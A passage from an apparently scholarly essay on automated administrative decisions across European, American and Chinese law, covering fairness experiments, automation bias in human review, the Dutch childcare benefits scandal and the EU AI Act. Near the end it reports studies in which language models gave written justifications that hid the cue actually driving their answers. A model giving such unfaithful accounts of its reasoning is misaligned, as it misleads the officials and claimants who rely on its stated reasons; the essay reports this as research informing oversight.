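Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, proposes letting the machine decide while still taking the dignitary reasons seriously. He thinks automation can fulfil the basic aims of administrative law, because software applies the legislature's policy more faithfully than thousands of officials would. He cites a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one office that decided disability benefits. One judge granted fewer than 10 per cent of the claims and another more than 90 per cent. A claimant's chances there depended heavily on which judge she drew, and a machine is unlikely to be less consistent.

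Coglianese expects an automated state to lack empathy. The *Mathews* test hardly considers whether officials listen or show concern, so an accurate and cheap system should pass it easily while leaving people with nobody to talk to. He suggests a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision, which would bring back human flaws for the sake of one virtue. Courts could require agencies to give people help and contact with a person when an important interest is at stake, much as *Goldberg* required a hearing. Automation could free staff for this work. By one estimate, US federal employees spend only 2 per cent of their time communicating with the public and others outside their agencies.

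For the warehouse worker who earned too much, the right to empathy could be more useful than a second look at her file. Someone could explain the refusal, tell her about other help and acknowledge that the year had been hard. But the right separates the person who listens from the machine that decides, and Fuller's account of adjudication requires a connection between them. Avery and Quiñones's finding suggests that claimants may resent being asked for their story if it has no effect. The listener should at least be able to send the case back with new facts. The right to empathy would then include something very like the right to contest a decision.

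### What people think of robot judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* reports two experiments on how fair people find such decisions. In the first, 1,710 American adults, chosen to resemble the US population, each read one of three stories in which John Smith sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail after police found marijuana in his car, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The versions differed in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow how the decision was made. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. The second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

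| Change in the average fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is understandable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision almost exactly as fair as a human judge who did neither. A hearing did not raise the human judge's rating significantly more than the algorithm's. Using an algorithm lowered fairness ratings by about the same amount for the refund as for the prison sentence, even though the prison sentence put someone's liberty at stake. The effects were fairly small, and the type of decider and the hearing together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings.

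The researchers also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. About 29 per cent of the gap came from a belief that it was less accurate, and 27 per cent from a belief that it was less thorough, even though the story had described both deciders as highly accurate. Another 12 per cent came from doubts that it understood John's perspective, and only 2 per cent from a feeling that he had less opportunity to speak. They infer that the gap may shrink as machines prove their accuracy, but admit that their estimates depend on assumptions nobody can verify. The 2 per cent shows that people thought John had nearly as much of a say before the machine. It does not show that being heard is unimportant, because the hearing itself clearly raised the ratings.

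Later experiments have found the same gap in other settings. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people online about moving refugees between regions, allocating daycare places and admitting students to university. People rated the automated procedure as less fair in all three cases, and reasons tailored to the individual raised the ratings. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people rated decisions by AI judges as significantly less fair than those by human judges, but rated decisions made by a human and an AI together as about as fair as human ones.

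The most troubling result comes from the team behind the robot court study. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants that added a judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the last word. This closed the gap even when the judge scrutinised the recommendation only minimally. It closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly in some other groups.

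People do not always prefer a human decision-maker. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment about redistributing money in which more than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a person to decide. Worries about human bias did not explain their choice. Yet participants rated the decisions more favourably when a person had made them, and their ratings depended mostly on what they stood to gain and on their own ideas of fairness.

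None of these experiments compares Europeans, Americans and Chinese, so they cannot show whether the three legal traditions reflect different public feelings. "Having Your Day in Robot Court" warns that its American results may not carry over, and mentions the People's Republic of China when asking whether judges have the same role everywhere. A Chinese driver who is used to paying fines in an app may well react differently from an American who has never seen a machine decide a case. This difference would be worth testing, because lawyers in all three places make claims about what people feel.

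### Why the ratings cannot settle it

The ratings are relevant to some arguments. People who think a procedure is fair are more likely to obey the result, so any government has an instrumental reason to care about the ratings. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* makes this kind of argument in European law, arguing from the right to a fair trial that AI judges could damage people's perceptions of procedural justice. Mashaw's claim about self-worth can also be partly tested. If most people felt no worse after an automated refusal, his theory would lose some support.

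But a person can feel fairly treated when she is not. The robot court researchers imagine governments that hold long hearings which change nothing, or give soothing explanations that are untrue. A person can also feel wronged when she is not. The researchers' participants marked down an algorithm partly because they thought it inaccurate, although the story had told them it was accurate, and a mistaken belief about the error rate cannot make a correct refusal wrongful. Feelings also change with habit. Huq expects that what strikes us today as dehumanising may seem sensible and mundane to our children. If the wrong consisted of feelings, it would disappear once people got used to machine decisions.

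Participants in the fairness experiments were also mostly judging what had happened to a stranger in a story. The theories of Waldron, and of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, concern what an authority owes the person in front of it, and would hold even if everyone in the sample were content. The experiment with minimal human scrutiny shows that the public may find a procedure as fair as a human decision when an official only glances at the software's refusal before signing it. The official has still given the claimant almost none of the attention that is supposed to justify requiring a human decision.

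## Whether human review protects the person concerned

Lawyers in Europe, the United States and China all rely on a person somewhere in the procedure to weigh the case, hear an appeal or check a camera's record. On paper, an official who signs a refusal after a glance can appear to provide any of these safeguards. Whether she helps the claimant is mostly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it in several ways.

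### When the human looks

Human oversight requires people to design, monitor or review an automated system so that they can correct it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual classification, in which a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches the system and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets its objectives and checks its overall performance. For a claimant, it is more useful to ask when the human looks, because the timing determines what that person can see.

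Before an office switches a system on, a reviewer has the rules, the data and the test results. She could enter ten invented claimants with irregular shifts into the warehouse worker's form and see that multiplying one month's pay by twelve gives absurd results. A reviewer in Idaho could have asked why the budget formula was based on so few of the available records. Neither reviewer could have foreseen every unusual case the system would handle.

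While the system runs, a supervisor can see patterns, such as a jump in refusals or a group that the software stops far more often than others. She can also notice that a learned model has become less accurate since training. But she sees the warehouse worker as one refusal among thousands and knows nothing about the overtime.

A person who reviews the machine's output has a single file and can ask the claimant about it. No one else in the process is likely to learn about the claimant's overtime. But the reviewer cannot easily notice that the same fault has affected four hundred other people, because each refusal looks ordinary on its own.

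Rules on automated decisions rely mainly on people reviewing individual cases, so it matters a great deal how well people do this.

### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials remain free to depart from the software's output, which is roughly what the Wisconsin court relied on in *Loomis*. A few require that the human involvement be meaningful. Green found that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence is against this. He also argues that the policies do harm, because agencies and vendors can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who has the last word.

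The best-known problem is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students working on a simulated flight task missed problems that an automated aid failed to flag, and acted on its wrong advice. An older explanation, which *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) traces to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work, is that automation leaves people with the job of monitoring, which they do worst. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people worked on labelling tasks with AI suggestions, and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI.

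People do not always defer to machines. In one pair of experiments, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and they showed no general automation bias. They did rely on the prediction when it was of poor results for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A reviewer who relies on predictions in this way adds her own prejudice to any bias in the software.

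Officials sometimes stop following an algorithm's advice. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to the recommendations of a risk tool and then drifted back to their old habits, according to a 2018 study that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites. Whether that was bad depends on whether the judges or the tool made better decisions. Green's survey found that officials who override algorithms often do so wrongly, and in ways that can widen racial disparities.

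### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

A reviewer can therefore fail by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one, and a remedy for one may worsen the other. For example, warning officials that the software makes mistakes may lead them to distrust it when it is right.

Both failures appear in an experiment that Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps, the US benefit for buying groceries. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy in advance, so it was right 53 per cent of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

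Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the questions where the researchers could compare the groups, caseworkers on their own were right 38 per cent of the time, and those who saw a wrong suggestion were right less than 20 per cent of the time. The drop was largest on easy questions, where caseworkers on their own were right 75 per cent of the time and wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

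Caseworkers using a chatbot that was always right still answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. That was three times the control group's score, but they could have got every answer right by always agreeing with the chatbot. Caseworkers' opinions of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (the correlation was 0.04). They reported following the chatbot about 70 per cent of the time, and there was no significant difference in agreement between accurate and inaccurate chatbots. Years of experience hardly helped.

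These caseworkers advise clients rather than decide claims, and they must know a dozen or more programmes. The questions were deliberately hard because they were based on errors that government officials make. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because they thought inattention was similar in real offices, which seems reasonable.

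When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which lets it collect without a trial. Staff at the Los Angeles court manually review up to 30,000 such requests a year, with about four minutes for each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted the judgment. In 4 per cent, the creditor should have received nothing, for instance because the claim was too old or essential evidence was missing. In another 10 per cent, the amount was too high. Of 92 requests they sampled before knowing the outcome, six should have been rejected, but the court rejected none.

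No software had advised those staff. Four minutes for a file of about 55 pages was enough to turn careful lawyers into a formality.

The team then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per file. Half also had a language-model assistant that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and quoted the supporting passage from the file. The students with the assistant were more accurate and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided.

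| Share of correct answers | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles debt files, average of seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Food-stamp questions, weakest chatbots | 49% | 53–73% | 57% |
| Food-stamp questions, best chatbots | 49% | 96–100% | 76% |

In the court study, students working with the machine did better than the machine alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the food-stamp study, caseworkers missed nearly half of the improvement that a near-perfect chatbot offered. The most likely reason the results differed is that the students could check a quotation against the page in seconds, while the caseworkers had only the chatbot's answer. The tasks also differed, so this remains a guess until someone tests the same task with and without quotations. Gosciak and colleagues are working on a similar test.

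### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare. The benefits branch of the tax administration, Toeslagen, pays in advance and settles the amount afterwards, so a parent who claimed too much has to give money back. From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen ran a risk model every month before the payments went out. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones, for both childcare and rent benefit, and the riskiest applications and changes went to an official for manual handling. Toeslagen withheld payment until the official had finished. One stated purpose was to protect applicants from mistakes.

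The system supported decisions, and an official handled every file it selected, so a ban on solely automated decisions would hardly have affected it.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), found that the model used applicants' nationality for one of its indicators from at least March 2016 to October 2018. It also examined how officials used nationality when they assessed applications and looked for organised fraud. In two fraud inquiries, officials had responded to a suspicion by requesting the data of every applicant of a certain nationality. The authority judged the use of nationality in the model and in the fraud inquiries discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Removing nationality from the model did not make it fair. An analysis in April 2022 found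 that another indicator, derived from age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people whom the model sent for manual handling were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

Selection alone would have meant a delay and some paperwork. Parents were ruined by the way officials applied the law. If a parent could not document a small part of the costs, the tax office reclaimed the whole benefit. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration at Groningen, gave the example of a parent who cannot account for €10 and has to repay €10,000. He said that the statute had not required this, and that the courts had not been obliged to "rubber stamp" it. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the practice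 for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

*The Venice Commission and Transnational Constitutional Advice* recounts how thousands of parents were labelled fraudsters and faced demands for large sums over minor mistakes in their paperwork. Many could not find out what they had done wrong. DutchNews.nl's *Council of Europe slams the Netherlands over benefit scandal failings* (2021) describes a culture of withholding information. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

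People were involved at every stage, but what they could notice was limited. The official with a flagged file saw one family with a gap in its receipts, and the gap was usually real. She did not see the families with the same gap whom the model had not flagged, and Amnesty International found that she did not learn why the model had flagged this one. However carefully she checked the papers, applying the rule as her office understood it led her to send the ruinous demand. Judges then examined the same file under the same reading of the law.

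Ferrari Zumbini uses the case to argue that authorities must monitor the overall pattern of a system's results, because no single decision would have revealed the disproportionate effect on foreigners. A proper review before the launch might also have kept the nationality indicator out of the model, but Toeslagen's management did not adopt the model's data protection assessment until March 2021, sixteen months after the model last ran.

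The algorithm explains only part of the scandal. If Toeslagen had picked files at random, the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined just as many families per file checked, although it would have spread the harm more evenly across the population. In the fraud inquiries, officials singled out a nationality on their own initiative. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) called the failings serious and systemic, involving all branches of government, but added that the mechanisms of the rule of law did eventually work. They worked too late for any family that had already lost its home.

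Many Dutch scholars concluded that officials need more discretion to treat people as individuals. Ranchordas (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, agrees that citizens had become data points to the state, but thinks broad discretion would conflict with consistency and the rule of law, so tailor-made solutions should remain exceptional. The fraud inquiries support her caution, because officials had plenty of discretion in them and used it against people of one nationality. A hardship clause for disproportionate repayments would have been narrower and probably sufficient for most of the families.

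### What a token reviewer is worth

A reviewer who only clicks "confirm" does not satisfy the dignity argument from recognition. In Austria, according to Ferrari Zumbini, an authorised person must approve written decisions even when software generated them. This identifies who is responsible but does not show that anyone thought about the case. The Dutch case suggests a harder problem for defenders of the argument, because people did handle the parents' files, sometimes at length, and still saw the parents as members of a suspect category. A rule that requires human review cannot require the reviewer to recognise the person concerned.

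The narrower reading of dignity, which requires only reasons and an effective answer, fits the Dutch case better because these are what the officials failed to provide.

Under the American *Mathews* balancing test, an official who confirms everything costs the agency a salary and prevents no errors, and one who rejects good advice adds errors. If reviewers reduced a program's accuracy from at least 96% to 76%, as the caseworkers did with their quiz answers, the test would favor removing them. The Los Angeles students gave about one more correct answer per hundred than the assistant did alone, while the $60 check in the earlier example had to prevent two errors per hundred to be worth buying. Human review is most worthwhile where the software is bad, as with Michigan's MiDAS, and an agency that has not measured its software's accuracy does not know whether this applies to it.

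In China, the objection to a weak reviewer is different. An official who can correct an output can also falsify it, as officials in Henan did when they turned depositors' health codes red. The risk may be tolerable if an independent court can examine the change, but where courts defer to the administration, an official's power to override gives the claimant very little and gives the official a means of pressure or favouritism. Fu supported automation partly because it removes the influence of a friend at the police station, which an unrecorded override would restore. At the least, the system should record who changed a result, when and on what ground, and somebody outside the office should read the record.

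### Better reviewers, or fewer reviews

Defenders of human review can fairly say that most of these studies show what happens when people do the job under bad conditions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reviewers should know that they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding it should not harm their careers, which rules out judging them by the number of files they close. That list should also include a source of information other than the machine, such as the payslips or a conversation with the claimant, because a reviewer who has only the score cannot check it.

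The Los Angeles figures suggest that time and a checklist improve review considerably. Students without any AI rejected about 73 per cent of the files that should have been rejected, while the court had rejected none of the six in its sample. The numbers are small and the files were not the same, but the gap is large. The research assistants who audited the files needed about 14 minutes for each. At that rate, reviewing 30,000 requests a year would take roughly 7,000 hours, against 2,000 at present. If 4 per cent of the judgments are wholly unjustified, the 5,000 extra hours could prevent up to 1,200 of them. Even if reviewers caught only half, preventing each wrongful judgment would take about a day's work. That seems worthwhile when the alternative is that someone loses part of her wages over a debt that the creditor could not lawfully collect.

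The design of the tool can also help. Making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's reduces over-reliance, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports from an experiment published in 2021, but people prefer and trust designs without this requirement. An agency that lets staff choose the tool will therefore probably end up with one that leads to more over-reliance. Regulators also need evidence of how reviewers behave. Uber, for example, now says that humans review its suspensions, which could be tested by measuring how often they reverse the software's decisions, both overall and in planted cases where the software is wrong.

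Better conditions for the reviewer do not give the claimant a part in the procedure. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the operator's judgement rather than the person the decision affects. Review on request answers that criticism by letting the machine decide and reserving human time for cases where someone objects and can bring facts that the machine lacked. When Idaho officials reconsidered contested budgets by hand, they raised well over half of them, which suggests that complaints are often justified.

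Review on request is weak because most people do not complain. Only 6 per cent of defendants in debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court respond. Some of the others owe the money and see no use in answering, but the audit shows that a fair number had a good defence. Green objects to such review because it leaves the injured person to discover the fault and prove it.

He would move the main safeguard to before adoption. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show by experiment that its reviewers can do what the policy expects of them. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process. This procedure would probably have caught the nationality indicator, but it might not have caught the all-or-nothing rule, which officials and judges had accepted for years without prompting from a computer.

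An agency can also check cases that nobody has contested. In the Los Angeles audit, three trained people read each of 188 finished files and found a failure rate that the court had not known about. A benefits office could do this every few months with a random sample of its refusals and some of the claims it paid without question. In the Netherlands, checking the paid claims would have revealed more than checking the refusals, because it would have shown how many unflagged families had the same gaps in their receipts.

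## Which decisions advanced AI systems may take

An office that rechecks a sample of its refusals may one day find that its software makes fewer mistakes than its staff. The form used to refuse the warehouse worker could only multiply last month's pay by twelve. A housing office can now use a language model to identify the overtime in her payslips, send her a letter to check whether it was a one-off, and draft a decision with reasons. Legislators wrote most of the rules on automated decisions when software could do none of this, so it matters whether the rules depended on those limits.

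### Where each tradition puts the limit

Under the dignity argument, whether software may decide depends on the kind of decision. The strong form of the argument requires recognition by another person, so software may find that the warehouse worker's income exceeds a limit but may not judge whether she has tried hard enough to find work. A better model would not change this, because the objection does not depend on how well software judges. Martini and Nink's narrower reading requires only reasons, a chance to reply and a review, so it would let a machine judge her effort too. A model that can read her letter makes those safeguards easier to provide.

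American due process weighs error, stakes and cost under *Mathews* rather than listing forbidden decisions. On the invented figures used earlier, an agency with an accurate enough model could drop its human check when $3,000 was at stake. It should also be possible to reinstate that check. If a vendor replaces the model with a version that handles ordinary files better and unusual ones worse, last year's error rate is no longer good evidence.

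Most Chinese administrative lawyers would ask who authorised the system and which administrative organ is responsible for it. Without authorisation, even an accurate system may not impose burdens on people. Fu also asks whether the system performs an official's duties well, but treats this as a condition for authorisation, not a substitute for it.

If a model's error rate in benefit cases fell from 5 to 1 per cent, an American agency would gain a reason to remove its human reviewers, and a Chinese agency would gain an argument for seeking authorisation to automate the decisions. Someone who believes that dignity requires recognition by another person would still have no reason to accept automated decisions.

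### The EU's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count housing and invalidity benefits as essential but leave out tax relief. The guidelines also cover a tool that only flags claims for an official to investigate, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. On this reading, the Dutch childcare model would probably have been high-risk, although it never decided a claim.

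The draft also distinguishes between two chatbots that an official might consult. A chatbot that gives her the applicant's age is exempt, provided she reviews the information. If the chatbot instead answers legal questions about the applicant's case, it is high-risk, even though she makes the decision and remains responsible for it. The food-stamp experiment supports this distinction, since wrong suggestions about the rules misled many caseworkers.

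Under the Act's current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override any result and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

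Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to consider an individual's claim, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A system that decides thousands of claims a day might satisfy the article with a few supervisors, a good dashboard and a stop button. Only Article 22 of the GDPR would still require both a legal ground for leaving the decision to software and a person who can reconsider it.

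*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers, the firms that supply AI systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn officials that people trust machines too readily, but their employer decides how much time they have to review each file. The Act requires employers to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, but does not specify how much time they should have.

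None of these duties binds a benefits office yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, the Act should take full effect in 2028. Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An office that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duty applies.

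The amendments hardly deal with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. "Agentic AI" appears in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

### Italy reserves the decision, France the rules

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves some decisions to people, however accurate AI is. As Galetta and D'Ancona set out, public bodies are to use AI to work faster and better, and to keep that use traceable, but the official who decides remains solely responsible. Doctors likewise keep the final decision on treatment. The law is strictest for courts, where only the judge may interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, and adopt measures. AI may help to organise the courts' services, simplify judicial work and handle supporting administrative tasks.

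Judges in Italy and China thus work under nearly the same rule, though the two legal systems have little else in common here. The Italian rule has a weakness in ordinary offices. If a model drafts five hundred refusals a week for one official to sign, she bears sole responsibility for decisions she cannot have considered.

The French limit concerns the rules a system applies, not who signs the result. In June 2018, the Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let authorities base more individual decisions on an algorithm alone. Senators had objected that a self-learning algorithm would apply rules that nobody could determine in advance. The Council upheld the law because it only allowed authorities to apply rules and criteria they had defined beforehand. It added that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis for an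 individual decision. The authority must also be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the system treated their case. If describing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone.

Language models do not fit this limit neatly. Most do not change while an office uses them, so they do not themselves rewrite their rules. But the vendor may release a new version every few months, and the new version may treat the same letter differently. To comply with the ruling, an authority would have to test each version before adopting it. Even then, it would struggle to explain in detail how a model with billions of numerical parameters reached a result.

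### The American memoranda

The White House regulates federal agencies' use of AI through memoranda from its Office of Management and Budget (OMB). These do not bind the states, so they would not have helped the people in Idaho or Michigan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2024 memorandum required risk assessments, transparency and safeguards, and included a process for waivers. It distinguished systems that affect people's rights from systems that affect their safety.

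In April 2025, OMB rescinded that memorandum and replaced it with M-25-21, which has a single "high-impact" category for systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, keep human oversight and, where appropriate, give the people affected a timely human review. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* quotes the analyst Anex-Reis, who found "more overlap than I expected" between the two documents.

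Ferrari Zumbini finds that the new approach gives individuals a smaller part in the process, so they may get the information they need too late to defend themselves. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes each agency's chief AI officer as a change agent and advocate for AI. These officers must also reduce the risks of high-impact systems, and the two jobs will sometimes conflict.

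M-25-21 appears to remain the governing document. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on buying language models, still refers agencies to it. The reach of M-25-21 depends a good deal on the words "principal basis". In August 2026, the federal personnel office told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The European Commission's draft reaches nearly the opposite result for a tool that ranks applicants, because the ranking only has to influence the recruiter appreciably, even if the recruiter is free to ignore it.

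Human oversight also requires staff. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). On the logic of *Mathews*, an agency could justify removing human review by showing that its software works well enough alone, but a staff shortage is not evidence that it does.

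### Digital employees in China

China has no general statute on whether an AI agent may decide an administrative case, and Wang's finding that the law neither authorises nor prohibits automated administration also applies to agents. Under the October 2025 guidelines on language models in government, the models have a supporting role and agencies should check their output. Some local governments had already gone further. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek for tasks such as checking and drafting documents. A human "guardian" on the staff supervises each one.

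The guardian is a little like Italy's responsible official, but answers to the district's leaders rather than to the public. A citizen who thinks a digital employee misread her file would still have to bring her complaint against the administrative organ, through reconsideration or in court.

### Does the bar on machine discretion still hold?

German legislators kept software out of discretionary decisions because they doubted that it could weigh competing factors. Ferrari Zumbini notes that the Spanish region of Aragon adopted a similar ban in 2021 for decisions that require subjective criteria. Bans based on what software cannot do are becoming harder to justify, because a language model can compare a hardship letter with the guidance, ask for a missing document and explain why one consideration outweighs another.

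It may still do this badly. In Fu's test, DeepSeek's fine was well above the environmental bureau's. But the bureau's fine was not a correct answer either, and two bureaus might have differed by as much. A legislature that barred machines because it considered them incapable could settle the question by having experienced officials grade decisions without knowing whether a person or a model made them. If the officials could not tell the difference, or preferred the model's decisions, the legislature's reason for the ban would no longer hold.

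The bar could also rest on accountability, a ground that would survive that trial. A statute that grants discretion entrusts an official with a choice on the public's behalf. Her superior can dismiss her, a court can question her, and voters can remove the minister in charge. Ferrari Zumbini connects Germany's insistence on a human official with Article 20 of the Basic Law, which makes public authority accountable to citizens. Austria's rule that the highest organs must direct the administration comes from a similar idea. On this view, a model that chooses which families to excuse from a repayment exercises a power that nobody gave it, even if it chooses well.

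This argument is stronger than the one from incapacity, but it does not exclude software altogether. Spanish law attributes an automated act to the public authority even if no official took part, and Austrian tax law treats a decision as approved because the authority's own computer system generated it. In Fu's account, the administrative organ takes responsibility in much the same way. A minister, too, does not personally make the thousands of choices that officials make under her guidance. Excluding software altogether would require the further premise that somebody accountable must make the choice in each case, not only set the policy.

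The strength of the objection from public power then depends on how the system gets its policy. In one of Ferrari Zumbini's examples, an authority that automates a hospital waiting list has to decide beforehand how much weight to give a patient's age and how much to give the severity of her illness. The people who choose those weights can defend them in public. The objection is strongest when a learned model derives the weights from past decisions, because then nobody chose them.

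A language model working from a written hardship policy falls somewhere in between. The ministry wrote the policy, but training shaped how the model understands a word like "exceptional". The ministry could publish the policy, run the model on several hundred test cases and approve the pattern of results along with the wording. It would then control the model about as well as it controls its officials through guidance, and perhaps better. But it would lose the official who sees a solution that the policy did not anticipate. Ferrari Zumbini thinks finding such a solution is harder than correcting a machine's error, because the reviewer has to imagine an option that the system never proposed.

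Germany's bar on automating discretionary decisions, in Section 35a, covers only fully automated acts, so a model may draft a discretionary refusal for an official to sign. Because reviewers often accept what a machine drafts, the bar may do more to ensure that an official signs the refusal than that the official makes the decision.

### Are the written reasons the real ones?

A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any outcome, and those reasons need not describe what produced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to choose (A) more often, even where it was wrong, and justified the choice with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Two years later, researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions and examined the cases where a model used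 the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. These models are now old, so an agency should run such a test on the model it means to use.

Officials also give reasons other than the ones they acted on. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it.

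If the criteria are fixed, a court can work out for itself whether the warehouse worker qualifies, so a false account of how the software reached its decision does her little lasting harm. A discretionary decision, however, can be unlawful because of what caused it. A refusal that fully complies with the guidance is still discriminatory if the applicant's nationality changed the outcome. The reasons a model generates are therefore least trustworthy as evidence in the cases where its ability to exercise judgement is most useful.

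Ferrari Zumbini observes that with learned models an authority has to work backwards from the result to the reasons. This is risky when the model can produce plausible reasons on request. But the authority can test a model in a way it cannot test an official, by running the same file a hundred times with only the nationality changed and checking whether the outcome changes. The results are better evidence than the model's own explanation of its decision.

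The check works only if the agency has kept the file, the instructions and the exact version of the model. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that a US agency's use of an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether it does depends on circumstances such as whether the agency relied on the material in making a decision. Staff may destroy some intermediate records once they have created the next one. An agency that kept a refusal letter but deleted the instructions behind it would lose the means of testing the letter's explanation.

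For decisions with fixed criteria, an office can avoid most of the problem by dividing the work. The model reads the payslips and extracts the figures, the claimant confirms them, and a rule-based program applies the income limit. The program's steps are then the actual reasons for the decision, and the claimant can dispute any of them.

### Three cases

| | Permit for tables on a pavement | Ending a disability benefit | A citizen's own AI agent |
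|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Software may decide | A person must judge him, or at least answer him first | Acceptable if she can still speak for herself |
| Due process | Software may decide, with a simple appeal | Depends on measured errors, with a great deal at stake | Useful help in contesting decisions |
| Chinese administrative law | Software may decide under published conditions | Probably needs legislative authorisation | Needs an identified person who answers for it |

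**A routine permit.** A café applies to put four tables on the pavement. The town requires insurance, a fee and a clear strip for pedestrians, which a model can measure from the café's plan. The decision does not judge the owner as a person, little is at stake, and Chinese offices already issue business licences automatically. Granting such a permit automatically is the easiest case to justify in all three traditions, provided a person reviews the refusals.

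Granting a permit can still harm someone who was not a party to the application. For example, a wheelchair user may find that the plan left out a lamp post. The town could publish each permit and allow a few weeks for objections, which would help her more than having an official glance at the plan.

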